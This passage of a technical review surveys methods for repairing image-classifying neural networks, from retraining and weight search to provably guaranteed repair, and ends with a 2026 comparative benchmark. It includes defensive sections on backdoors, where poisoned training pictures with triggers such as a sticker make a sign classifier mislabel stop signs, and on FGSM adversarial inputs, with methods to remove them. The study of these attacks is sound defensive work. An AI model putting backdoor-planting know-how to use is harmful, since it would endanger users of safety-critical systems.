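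Ren and colleagues tested FSGMix on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, where it clearly beat plain further training. Its lead over AugMix, an existing method that mixes the same operations at random, was smaller. Guidance from the failures added less than one percentage point to accuracy on similar failures when the training included the original data, and between four and five points when it used only the failures. FSGMix may therefore be most useful to a firm without the original data.

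The test also favored FSGMix, because Ren and colleagues created the failures with random mixtures of the same seven operations that FSGMix uses. Operations such as rotation and contrast changes don't reproduce real conditions like fog on a camera lens. They measured accuracy only on altered images, so their results don't show how many unaltered images the repair caused the model to misclassify.

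*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) dealt with weather, blur and noise more directly by using style transfer, which copies the look of one picture onto the contents of another. For example, it can add the fog from a picture of a lorry to a clear picture of a car. The car picture keeps its label, and nobody has to write an operation that imitates fog. The method also clusters the failures so that the new training pictures cover them better. Yu and colleagues tested it on fifteen kinds of degradation and reported better accuracy on both degraded and clean pictures.

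Fog added to training images may still differ from real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. If a program spreads the same haze over a whole picture, training on that picture would do little to help the network detect a pedestrian 80 metres away in real fog.

Hazem Fahmy and colleagues presented HUDD in 2021. It finds real pictures for retraining instead of making artificial ones. For each failing image, it computes a heatmap, a record of how much each neuron (a small unit in a layer) contributed to the output. It then clusters failures with similar heatmaps, on the theory that they probably share a cause. An engineer looking through a cluster might notice that every picture shows a face turned away from the camera. HUDD then selects unlabelled pictures that resemble those in the clusters, people label them, and the network retrains with them.

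Clustering a network's failures saves labelling work, because people label only the pictures likely to help. Engineers can also use the clusters before a repair is ready. If one cluster consists of pictures taken facing a low sun, for example, a company can restrict driving when the sun is low while it collects more data. But a cluster shows only what the failures have in common, which may not be what caused them.

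### Searching for better values for a few weights

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) borrows an idea from tools that repair ordinary programs. These tools locate suspicious lines of code and try changes until the program passes its tests. Arachne locates suspicious weights and tries changes to them in the same way.

A weight is worth changing if it matters a lot for failing inputs and little for passing ones. Arachne measures this in two ways. One is the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the network's error changes as the weight changes. The other is the weight's influence on the final output *O*. For a weight *wᵢⱼ* that connects neuron *i* to neuron *j*, whose outputs are *oᵢ* and *oⱼ*,

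*forward impact* = (*oᵢwᵢⱼ* / Σₗ *oₗwₗⱼ*) × ∂*O*/∂*oⱼ*

The fraction is the share of neuron *j*'s input that arrives through this weight, and the other factor is how strongly neuron *j* affects the output. Arachne computes both measures on the failing inputs and on an equal number of passing ones. For each measure, it divides the result on the failing inputs by one plus the result on the passing inputs. It then keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both ratios. In the main tests, this left between 8 and 14 weights on average.

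To check this step, the researchers altered a single weight until at least 0.1 per cent of the network's outputs changed. Arachne ranked that weight above a randomly chosen other weight more than 99 per cent of the time. But the smallest network had about 79,000 weights, so even a weight ranked in the top 1 per cent can have hundreds of unaltered weights ahead of it. Ordinary errors are harder to trace because many weights cause them jointly. Ren and colleagues doubt that the approach can work at all in networks with complicated connections, where the effect of one weight spreads throughout the network.

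Once Arachne has chosen the weights, it searches for new values by differential evolution. It starts with 100 candidate patches, each a list of values for the chosen weights. To improve a candidate, it picks three others, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and forms a trial patch from

*x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂ − *x*₃)

where *F* is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If a weight is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 in the three candidates and *F* is 0.5, the trial value is 0.6. The trial replaces the old candidate if it scores at least as well. The steps are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink as they converge.

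This describes the later version of Arachne, published in a journal in 2023. The original used particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves through the space of possible values, pulled partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best found by any candidate. The difference matters because later papers often compare their methods with the original.

### How the score trades fixes against regressions

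Arachne gives an input a score of 1 if the patched network gets it right and 1 / (*loss* + 1) if it doesn't, so a near miss scores more than a confident mistake. The score of a whole patch is

*sum over passing inputs* + *α* × *sum over failing inputs*

The researchers normally set *α* to 10. Suppose a wrong output has a loss of 1 and so scores 0.5. Fixing one failing input then raises the total by 10 × 0.5 = 5, while breaking a passing input lowers it by only 0.5. The search will therefore accept up to nine regressions for one fix, whereas it would accept none if *α* were 1.

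In CIFAR-10, the most common error was labelling cats as dogs. With *α* at 10, the patch raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by 37, so the repair had largely just moved the boundary between the two classes. With *α* at 1, the patch fixed and broke far less.

Sohn and colleagues compared their repair method, Arachne, with Apricot, an earlier method that trains several copies of a network on parts of the data and uses the copies' weights to adjust the original. They targeted the three most common kinds of error in each of five networks. Arachne's patches fixed an average of 61.3 per cent of errors of the same kind on images not used in the repair. Apricot fixed 10.2 per cent and took tens of times longer.

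This was a good result for its time, but it makes Arachne look better than it is. Apricot aims to improve overall accuracy, which is a different task. The researchers also cut Apricot's extra training from 20 passes through the data to five because the full procedure took too long. Apricot changed nothing on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, but the two methods did about equally well in most cases on the networks for clothing and German traffic signs. The 61.3 per cent figure counts cats that were no longer misclassified as dogs, but doesn't subtract any dogs that were newly misclassified.

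Arachne did much worse on failures of many kinds at once. Given a random tenth of a CIFAR-10 network's errors, it fixed 10.8 per cent of them. The paper's text gives the share of correct outputs that Arachne broke as 0.31 per cent, but the detailed results give 3.1 per cent. The larger figure must be correct, because the patches fixed about 200 errors across the whole test set but left the network with 14 fewer right answers than before.

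### Using the training history to avoid regressions

In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce such regressions. They reasoned that an error should be easier to fix if the network used to get that input right. Networks often forget some images while learning others, so the team compared the finished network with a copy saved one training pass earlier.

Let *R* be the weights that strongly influence the images the network forgot during that last pass, *D* the weights that changed most, and *L* the weights that strongly influence the images it newly learned. NeuRecover changes only the weights in

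(*R* ∩ *D*) \ *L*

These are the weights that belong to both *R* and *D*, with any that also belong to *L* left out. It then searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation, using this score:

(*share of failing inputs fixed* + 1) / (*loss on failing inputs* + 1) + *α* × (*share of passing inputs kept* + 1) / (*loss on passing inputs* + 1)

Here *α* multiplies the term for outputs that stay correct, so raising it makes the repair more cautious, whereas raising *α* in Arachne makes the repair more aggressive.

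The researchers compared NeuRecover with Arachne and with retraining the network from scratch on a larger set that included the failures. One test targeted cats labelled as dogs. Each cell below gives the share of misclassified cats that the method fixed, then the share of all previously correct outputs that it broke.

| Network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
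| VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| VGG19 | 5.9% / 2.0% | 49.4% / 23.7% | 9.4% / 8.5% |

NeuRecover caused the fewest regressions, but it also fixed the fewest misclassified cats. On the 8-layer network, it fixed about 56 and broke about 131 outputs that had been right.

Tokui and colleagues argue that a cautious repair is useful when people have to investigate every new failure, and that retraining causes problems because it changes which inputs the network gets right, even when accuracy rises. This argument is reasonable for safety-critical systems, but when they tried to fix failures of all kinds on traffic signs, retraining fixed more errors and broke fewer correct outputs than NeuRecover on two of the three networks. On the 8-layer network, retraining fixed 45.7 per cent of errors and broke 1.1 per cent of correct outputs, while NeuRecover fixed 13.4 per cent and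 broke 1.7 per cent.

The comparison with Arachne also has limits. Arachne's code had not been published, so Tokui and colleagues wrote their own implementation from a description of the original version, which chose weights using only failing inputs. The later version also uses passing inputs and might have caused fewer regressions. NeuRecover needs a copy of the model saved late in training, which a company that downloaded a finished model may not have.

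### Giving severe errors more weight

None of these scores distinguishes dangerous errors from trivial ones, although Sohn and colleagues note that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit sign is riskier than a mistake about parking. DistrRep, by Davide Li Calsi and colleagues (2023), distinguishes them when it combines its separate fixes.

The severity of errors can change the outcome of a search for patches. In an invented example, a driving network labels some pedestrians as posts and some cars as vans, and the search has found two patches, neither of which causes regressions.

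| | Pedestrians fixed | Cars fixed | Score with equal weights | Score with pedestrians weighted 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 30 | 34 | 70 |
| Patch B | 15 | 5 | 20 | 155 |

With equal weights, the search keeps A. It switches to B when a missed pedestrian is weighted more than 2.3 times as heavily as a mislabelled car.

Combining separate fixes is harder because they may change the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose the best fix for pedestrians raises a weight by 0.4 and the best fix for cars lowers it by 0.2. A plain average raises it by 0.1, while an average weighted 10 to 1 in favor of pedestrians raises it by about 0.35. The weighted result is close to the 0.4 increase for pedestrians, but the network must be tested again to be sure the fix still works.

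The score should also weight regressions by severity. If a repair affected stop signs the way Arachne affected cats, a car would recognise many more stop signs but would also stop at speed limit signs. That might be worthwhile, since running a stop sign is usually more dangerous than stopping needlessly, but the score should still penalise the needless stops.

Someone may also reasonably accept lower overall accuracy to make a network fairer. Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that classified faces as male or female and made more mistakes on women's faces than on men's. The repair raised accuracy on women's faces from 86.8 to 88.8 per cent. If they tested it on half of their held-out pictures, as their usual procedure implies, the repaired network classified about three more photographs of women correctly.

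### Removing a backdoor

Repair may also help against errors that an attacker causes. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a network learns from pictures an attacker adds to its training data. Each picture contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and has a label the attacker chose. The network learns to give that label whenever it detects the trigger. It still classifies ordinary pictures normally, so testing its accuracy on them won't reveal the backdoor. If a sign classifier had a backdoor, an attacker could make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit by putting the right sticker on the sign. Unlike the stickers that researchers computed for networks that were already trained, this one would work because the network had learned to respond to it during training.

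*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) introduced CARE, which looks for the neurons that cause an unwanted output. A neuron can be active whenever a trigger appears without affecting the label, so CARE tests for an effect by holding the neuron's output constant at a chosen value and measuring how the unwanted output changes on average. It then adjusts the weights of the most influential neurons with particle swarm optimisation.

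In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among neurons. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. Suppose neuron A alone raises the score for the wrong label by 0.2, neuron B alone adds nothing, and both together raise it by 0.8. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if second, so its share is 0.5. B adds nothing if it comes first and 0.6 if second, so its share is 0.3.

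The exact calculation is impractical for a whole network, since even 20 neurons have more than a million possible combinations, so the method, called SHARPEN, uses a fast approximation. It gives the same triggered picture to the backdoored network and a clean copy, computes each neuron's contribution in both, and selects the neurons whose contributions differ most. A search program then samples many small changes to those neurons' weights, tracks which changes work well together, and concentrates on the most promising combinations. Its score rewards removing the backdoor and penalises lost accuracy.

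The researchers planted three kinds of backdoor, triggered by a patch of pixels, a faint watermark or a slight warping of the picture. The table gives the average over all three. The attack's success rate is the share of pictures with a trigger that receive the attacker's label. The percentages are changes relative to the unrepaired network.

| Network and pictures | Attack success after CARE | Accuracy after CARE | Attack success after SHARPEN | Accuracy after SHARPEN |
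|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −97.9% | −5.8% | −98.7% | −1.0% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | −94.4% | −4.3% | −99.97% | +4.7% |
| VGG16, larger photographs | −0.8% | −2.2% | −91.9% | −5.3% |

SHARPEN's results are impressive, and this seems to be because it chooses the right neurons. When Sun and colleagues changed random neurons instead in one CIFAR-10 test, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.5 per cent. On the larger photographs, however, the watermark still worked about 13 per cent of the time after the repair, which matters because an attacker may need only one success.

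SHARPEN needs a clean copy of the network to find a backdoor, but an operator who has a clean copy could put it back into service instead of repairing the network. In the traffic-sign test this would probably have been the better choice, because the repaired networks were right only about 91 per cent of the time, while a network of the same design without a backdoor scored 99 per cent. Repair makes more sense if training done after the clean copy was saved also taught the network something the operator wants to keep, such as a new type of sign. The operator would also have to know about the trigger, since SHARPEN works from pictures that contain it.

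### Repairing a network against adversarial inputs

Sun and colleagues also tested SHARPEN on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. On traffic signs, the repair reduced the attack's success rate from 70 per cent to about 0.1 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than half a per cent. CARE reduced the success rate nearly as much, but lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent.

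The repaired network was tested on examples that had fooled the original one. An attacker who could study the repaired network would compute new examples for it, and this test gives little evidence of how well those would work. Changing some weights may stop an old attack simply because it was tailored to the old values.

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, left the weights alone and altered the network's internal signals as it runs. Their system, also called DeepProv, records which neurons respond to ordinary and adversarial inputs, and how strongly. It trains another network to tell the two kinds of record apart and works out which neurons matter most to that judgement. If a neuron responds only during attacks, DeepProv sets its output to zero. For other suspicious neurons, it replaces the output with a value typical of ordinary inputs. It keeps a change only if

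*change in accuracy on ordinary inputs* + *average change in accuracy under attack* > 0

On handwritten digits, DeepProv raised accuracy under an FGSM attack from 6 to 73 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet18 network's accuracy under the same attack from 11 to 65 per cent. The paper reports a loss of 1 to 2 per cent on ordinary pictures for this network, but its detailed results show a fall from 87.9 to 84.5 per cent.

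For ResNet18, Ben Hmida and colleagues had to add a detector for adversarial inputs, and DeepProv's changes apply only when the detector flags one. An adversarial input that the detector misses therefore reaches the unrepaired network. Still, engineers can switch such changes off more easily than they can reverse retraining, which is useful if a repair causes problems.

### Whether repairs reach beyond the collected failures

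Critics can object that all these methods fix only the known failures. The evidence is mixed, and whether a repair also fixes a new failure depends mostly on how similar that failure is to the known ones.

Arachne's repairs carried over well to new failures of the same kind. Its patches fixed 83 per cent of the cat images mislabelled as dogs that it used in the search, and 71 per cent of those it hadn't used. Across the 30 most common kinds of error in each of three datasets, the repair rate on new images averaged between 71 and 83 per cent of the rate on the images used for the repair. These averages leave out eight kinds of error that Arachne couldn't fix at all. Changing only a dozen weights probably helps, because that is too few to memorise a hundred images.

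The traffic-sign results are less reliable because there were so few failures that a difference of one or two images changes the rates a lot. Arachne fixed nine cases of the most common error in the images it used and eight in new images, but it made the results slightly worse for another kind of error.

Repairs carry over less well when new failures differ more from the repaired ones. Ren and colleagues tested their repaired networks on pictures altered with different mixtures of the same operations, and accuracy fell from 27 per cent to between 19 and 23 per cent. DeepProv's changes for FGSM also worked against a stronger attack that repeats similar small steps, raising ResNet18's accuracy to 66 per cent, but its changes for an attack that adds random squares hardly helped against FGSM. After DeepProv adapted the network to another attack, which transforms separate blocks of the picture,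 accuracy under FGSM was 5 per cent, less than half the accuracy without repair.

SHARPEN's high success rate on new pictures fits this pattern. The repair only has to break one association because every triggered picture contains the same kind of trigger, while fog, smoke and unfamiliar faces vary far more.

These experiments also started with many more failures than operators usually have. Ren and colleagues used 1,000, SHARPEN used a set of 1,000 test pictures, and Arachne used about 100 pictures of cats labelled as dogs. Zoox, by contrast, knew of one incident in heavy smoke. Its cameras may have recorded thousands of frames, but they would all show the same smoke on the same street, so a network could learn to handle them without learning to handle the next fire.

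## Repair with a mathematical guarantee

After retraining a network or searching for better weights, engineers have to test it to find out which known failures remain. Provable repair changes the network so that its outputs on specified inputs are proven to satisfy a specified condition. These inputs can be a list of images or a region containing infinitely many inputs.

*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), a paper on checking networks, gives the usual form of the condition:

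*c*·*f*(*x*) + *d* ≤ 0 for every *x* in *S*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of scores the network produces, *S* is the set of stated inputs, and the fixed numbers *c* and *d* express the requirement. For "pedestrian" to score at least as high as "post", for example, the score for "post" minus the score for "pedestrian" must be at most 0, and every other class needs a similar inequality. The set and the condition together are called a specification.

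Such a guarantee is attractive when errors can kill, because testers need an enormous number of images to rule out rare failures, and an attacker can still look for an untested input that causes an error. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs rules out such errors throughout that region.

### A repair worked out by hand

Take a network with one input and two units:

*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1)

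The function relu(*z*) is the larger of *z* and 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose that *f*(2) should be at least 1.5. The output weights are 1 and −1, and changing them by *d*₁ and *d*₂ gives

*f*(2) = 2(1 + *d*₁) + (−1 + *d*₂) = 1 + 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ ≥ 1.5

The repair should also keep the total change, |*d*₁| + |*d*₂|, as small as possible. Finding such a repair is a linear program, a problem in which each condition limits a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software can solve very large linear programs, and it either finds the smallest change or proves that no change meets the conditions.

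The smallest change is *d*₁ = 0.25, because *d*₁ counts double, but it also moves *f*(1) from 1 to 1.25. Engineers can prevent that by requiring *f*(1) to stay at 1, which forces *d*₁ to be 0 and *d*₂ to be 0.5. Then *f*(3) moves from 1 to 2, and the output at *x* = 101 is 51 instead of 1. If they also require *f*(3) to stay at 1, the program has no solution, because only the original weights keep both outputs at 1.

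### Why an inner layer is harder to repair

The last layer is easy to repair because its inputs stay fixed while its weights change. Inner layers are harder because changing their weights can also switch units on or off. Suppose engineers change the weight *w*, which starts at 1, in the second unit, relu(*wx* − 1). At *x* = 2, the network's output is 3 − 2*w* when *w* is above 0.5, but stays at 2 for any lower *w*. A linear program can't represent that change in slope, and a large network has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to try each one. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that an earlier exact method could repair only three points after running for a few days.

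Sotoudeh and Thakur solved this by making two copies of each unit. The activation copy keeps the old weights and determines whether the unit is on. The value copy has the repaired weights and supplies the number the unit passes on. In the example, the second unit is now on whenever *x* is above 1, whatever *w* is. The output at *x* = 2 is therefore always 3 − 2*w*, and the smallest repair lowers *w* to 0.75. The researchers proved that this works in general if the repair changes only one layer. If it changed two, the program would have to multiply unknowns by each other.

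The drawback is that the output can jump. With *w* at 0.75, the example's output is 1 at *x* = 1. Just above that point, the second unit turns on with a value of −0.25, and the output jumps to 1.25. Fu and Li (2021) object to these jumps in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. They matter most in networks that control a vehicle, because two nearly identical situations could produce noticeably different commands.

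### From single points to whole regions

The example's graph consists of straight pieces, so checking both ends of a piece covers every point between them. After the repair that kept *f*(1) at 1, the output rises in a straight line from 1 at *x* = 1 to 2 at *x* = 3, so it stays between 1 and 2 for every *x* in that range.

With more inputs, the pieces become flat-sided regions, which have corners instead of ends. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair changes only the value copies and does not move the regions' boundaries, so a program can list all the corners in advance and write conditions for each one. This method requires units like ReLU, whose graphs consist of straight pieces, but the repair of single points also works with units whose graphs are curved.

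The number of corners grows quickly, and the available software could list the regions only along lines or on two-dimensional slices.

### What the first experiments achieved

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks. The table shows the repair with the smallest loss for the photograph network and repairs of the last layer for the other two.

| | Photographs of objects | Foggy handwritten digits | Aircraft collision avoidance |
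|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the original network | 727,626 | 88,010 | 13,350 |
| Inputs the guarantee covers | 752 photographs | Every point on 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy copy | Every point on ten two-dimensional slices |
| Time | 8.5 minutes | 18 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Similar inputs outside the guarantee | Not tested | Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 65.5% | 5,176 of 5,466 errors fixed |
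| Loss on other inputs | 5.3 percentage points | 5.9 percentage points | None on 5,466 test points |

The 752 photographs were ones that image networks often get wrong, and this network had classified only 18.6 per cent of them correctly. After the repair it classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.6 to about 88 per cent. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the researchers chose the best layer to repair using the same photographs on which they measured the loss. They had no test of whether the repair also fixed similar failures, because the difficult photographs had no common feature. An operator who never encountered those 752 photographs again would have a less accurate network and no demonstrated benefit.

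Ordinary further training, known as fine-tuning, also fixed all 752 photographs, but it lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy and took over 80 minutes. On foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better than the repair in the table. It took under two seconds, raised accuracy on new foggy digits to 79.5 per cent and lost only 3.2 points on clear ones. With other settings it lost 31 points. Provable repair has fewer settings to get wrong, which is useful when there is little data for checking them.

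The aircraft network belongs to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It broke a safety rule that allows either of two advisories in certain situations. Linear conditions can't express this choice, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required the repaired network to give whichever of the two advisories the original network had scored higher. The rule applies to a five-dimensional region, which was more than their software could handle, so they picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

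The repaired network satisfies the rule everywhere on those slices, but it still violated the rule at 290 of the other test points. A slice has no thickness, so a real encounter would almost never fall exactly on one. The evidence that the repair works in flight would therefore come from ordinary testing, in which it fixed 5,176 errors outside the slices. That is a good result, especially since fine-tuning made 650 correct outputs wrong.

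### Keeping the original design

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method doubles the number of weights and needs software that can run the paired units. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduces APRNN, a method that avoids both problems. For each input under repair, APRNN adds conditions that keep each unit either on or off, normally as it was in the original network.

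In the example, the second unit has to stay on at *x* = 2, so 2*w* − 1 must be positive. The output is then 3 − 2*w*, and the smallest repair again lowers *w* to 0.75. This time the network is an ordinary one and its output doesn't jump. However, the added conditions may exclude a repair that would have worked, so one may exist even if APRNN finds none.

APRNN changes the weights of one layer and can also change the biases in that layer and all later ones. Biases are the fixed numbers that units add to their sums. Tao and colleagues used APRNN on large image networks, including VGG19, which has about 144 million weights. They report that it was faster than earlier provable methods and that its repairs carried over better to similar inputs.

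Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network. The patch works only on the linear region that contains the failure, meaning the set of inputs that switch on the same units. If *p*(*x*) is the correction needed there, the patch adds

*h*(*x*) = relu(*p*(*x*) + *K*·*g*(*x*) − *K*) − relu(−*p*(*x*) + *K*·*g*(*x*) − *K*)

The function *g* is 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, and *K* is at least as large as any correction. Inside the region, the formula reduces to *p*(*x*). Where *g* is 0, both terms are 0 and the output doesn't change.

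Suppose the example's inputs run from 0 to 3. The failure at *x* = 2 lies in the region from 1 to 3, and the smallest patch adds 0.5 throughout that region. The table compares the results.

| Repair | *f*(0.5) | *f*(1) | *f*(2) | *f*(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output weights, smallest change | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Output weights, keeping *f*(1) at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
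| Inner weight, as in APRNN | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Patch, as in REASSURE | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All the repairs meet the requirement at *x* = 2, but their side effects differ. The patch does not change outputs for distant inputs, and in Fu and Li's tests REASSURE changed other outputs less than the paired-unit method did. However, the patch also changes outputs in the faulty region that may have been correct. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE significantly worsened a network's performance in the regions it repaired.

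A patch for one image may also help very little with the next, because in a large image network a photograph taken a moment later usually switches on a slightly different set of units and so falls in another region. For a network with about 60 million weights, Fu and Li attached the patch near the end, where it acts on features the network has already extracted. This makes the calculation manageable and may help with similar images, but the method then no longer guarantees that very different images keep their old outputs.

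Each patch also makes the network larger. In a small aircraft network with about 3,000 weights, each patch added 66 weights on average. At that rate, patching all 87 faulty regions would add about 5,700.

### Correcting outputs while the network runs

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, use several corrected copies of a network instead of one repaired version. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network obeys a rule, first checks the whole region to which the rule applies. If the proof fails, the program splits the region in two and checks each half, and it keeps splitting until it can go no further. For each small region where the network still breaks the rule, it then makes a corrected copy:

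1. It finds an input that breaks the rule.
2. It identifies the neuron that contributes most to the violation and adjusts that neuron's output.
3. It runs the verifier again, and repeats the process until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit.

When the system is in use, a gate checks whether each input falls in one of these regions. If it does, the matching copy handles it. Otherwise, the original network does.

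Dong and colleagues tried 587 repairs on ACAS Xu networks and on classifiers of digits and small images. Between 95 and 98 per cent succeeded, depending on the type of network, and the average time ranged from about two to six and a half minutes. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on 97.5 per cent of outputs. That figure doesn't separate corrected errors from new ones, so it can't show whether the repairs did any damage.

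Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and correct its output afterwards. *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications* (2022) describes a final layer that enforces strict limits, but the layer has to solve an optimisation problem for every output. A simple limit can be enforced with one line of ordinary code, such as one that reduces a requested speed of 50 mph to a limit of 40.

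### Larger networks and other properties

Recent methods handle larger networks partly by editing only a small part of them. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees the labels of a chosen set of images for a newer type of image network. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies its method to ResNet152, a 152-layer image network, and to versions of the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The method can be limited to editing the last few layers, and the size of its linear program depends only on those layers, so the size of the whole network is a poor measure of how difficult the proof was.

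That method's guarantee applies to a network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Researchers use gradients to draw heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a label. In one example, ResNet152 labeled a stingray in a noisy photograph as a coral reef, and its heatmap had shifted away from the animal. The repair made the heatmap match the one for the clean photograph. This could help an engineer who suspects that a network relies on the background, but a correct heatmap doesn't guarantee a correct label.

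*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a repair method that guarantees a network treats similar people alike. The repaired network must make the same yes-or-no decision about a person however attributes such as sex or age are changed in their record.

To cover all these versions at once, ProF calculates lower and upper limits for each unit and passes them from layer to layer. Each unit's value always lies within its limits, but the limits can be much too wide. In the earlier example, if *x* lies between 1 and 3, relu(*x*) lies between 1 and 3 and relu(*x* − 1) between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives an output between −1 and 3, although the original network's output is always 1. Wide limits can force a larger repair than necessary, so ProF first trains the network to narrow them. It then uses more precise formulas to repair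 the last layer.

Ma and colleagues report that ProF reduced unfairness by about 96 per cent across full datasets and 93 per cent across all possible inputs, compared with 71 and 73 per cent for the best earlier method. These figures are measured, whereas the proof covers only the records used in the repair and their variations.

The method would be hard to apply to the unequal false match rates in police searches. A program can change a person's sex in a loan application that lists sex as a single entry, but no single pixel in a photograph represents sex or race.

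### Pedestrians cannot be specified in pixels

The same difficulty affects the most important guarantee in driving, that the network recognises every pedestrian. The set *S* would have to contain every grid of pixels that shows a pedestrian and exclude all others. Nobody knows how to write inequalities for that set. They would themselves form a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary. Engineers can specify particular photographs and small regions around them, but the proof then covers only those images and regions.

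Aircraft collision avoidance is easier because each input is a quantity with a known meaning. One of Fu and Li's rules requires the network to advise "strong right" if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They could write "near" and "from the left" as ranges of position and heading. A proof over those ranges would cover every encounter within them if the sensors reported the other aircraft's position correctly.

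Some parts of a driving system also work with positions and speeds. Engineers might prove that a planning network always brakes for an object whose predicted path enters the car's lane. But in Tempe, Uber's software predicted the collision too late, so a planner that followed this rule could still have failed to stop in time.

Supporters of provable repair can reply that engineers can specify useful properties even for images. One is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image don't change its label. For an image *x*₀ with correct label *y*, the requirement is

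if |*xⱼ* − *x*₀*ⱼ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *j*, then *f_y*(*x*) ≥ *f_k*(*x*) for every other class *k*

Here *ε* is the largest change allowed in any pixel. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) edited image classifiers to satisfy such conditions.

Attackers can compute new adversarial examples once a repair has stopped the old ones. A proof of local robustness rules out all adversarial examples, old or new, within *ε* of the specified image.

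But ordinary movement can exceed that limit. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *ε* is 0.03, and a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall. If she moves one pixel sideways, some pixels at the edge of her coat may change from 0.9 to 0.1. The new image is outside the proven region, although any driver would see the same scene. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign also changed some pixels by far more than *ε*.

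For face matching, engineers could require two photographs of different people to have a cosine similarity below the threshold, but cosine similarity is not a linear function of the network's weights. A linear program would need a stricter, linear condition instead, and the guarantee would still cover only that pair of photographs.

Explicit output limits are easier to justify. For flooded roads like the one in San Antonio, engineers could easily state a rule that the car must stop whenever its estimate of the water's depth exceeds a set limit. They could prove that a planning network obeyed the rule or enforce it with ordinary code, but they would still have to choose the right limit. Uber's limits on automatic braking were just as precise, and in Tempe they would have prevented the car from braking as hard as the road allowed.

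## How well repair methods work when compared

Researchers who propose a repair method usually test it themselves, on networks and images they chose, as Arachne's developers did when they compared it with Apricot. A fair comparison requires running all the methods on the same networks. You et al. did this with 16 methods for ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference.

### Sixteen methods on five networks

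The team started with 36 published methods. It dropped one for its age and 19 because it couldn't obtain, reproduce or adapt them, so an engineer looking for a method might find about half of them unusable. The team kept REASSURE but dropped the provable methods of Sotoudeh and Thakur and of Tao and colleagues.

All five networks classify single images.

| Pictures | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
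|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| Faces, in two classes (UTKFace) | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| Small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10) | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| The same, partly without colour (CIFAR-10S) | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

You et al. used separate images for repair and for the final test. They used a third set, for validation, to choose the best version of each repaired network. They ran every method three times on each dataset and averaged the results.

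Some earlier papers didn't keep these sets separate. You et al. cite the FSGMix and DeepRepair papers as examples of work that used test pictures for the repair or for choosing the best version. Choosing a version on test pictures is a less obvious mistake than training on them. Suppose a team tries 20 repairs, each of which changes 100 outputs on a test set of 5,000 pictures, and every change is as likely to break an output as to fix one. None of the repairs improves the network, but if their results are independent, the best of the 20 will seem to gain about 19 correct outputs on average, or 0.37 percentage points of accuracy. That gain will disappear on new pictures.

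### What the averages leave out

Of the 80 pairings of a repair method with a dataset, 63 produced a usable result. In ten, the method didn't suit the network or the data. In two it failed, once because it ran out of memory. In the other five it ran but lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent, and You and colleagues marked the network as corrupted.

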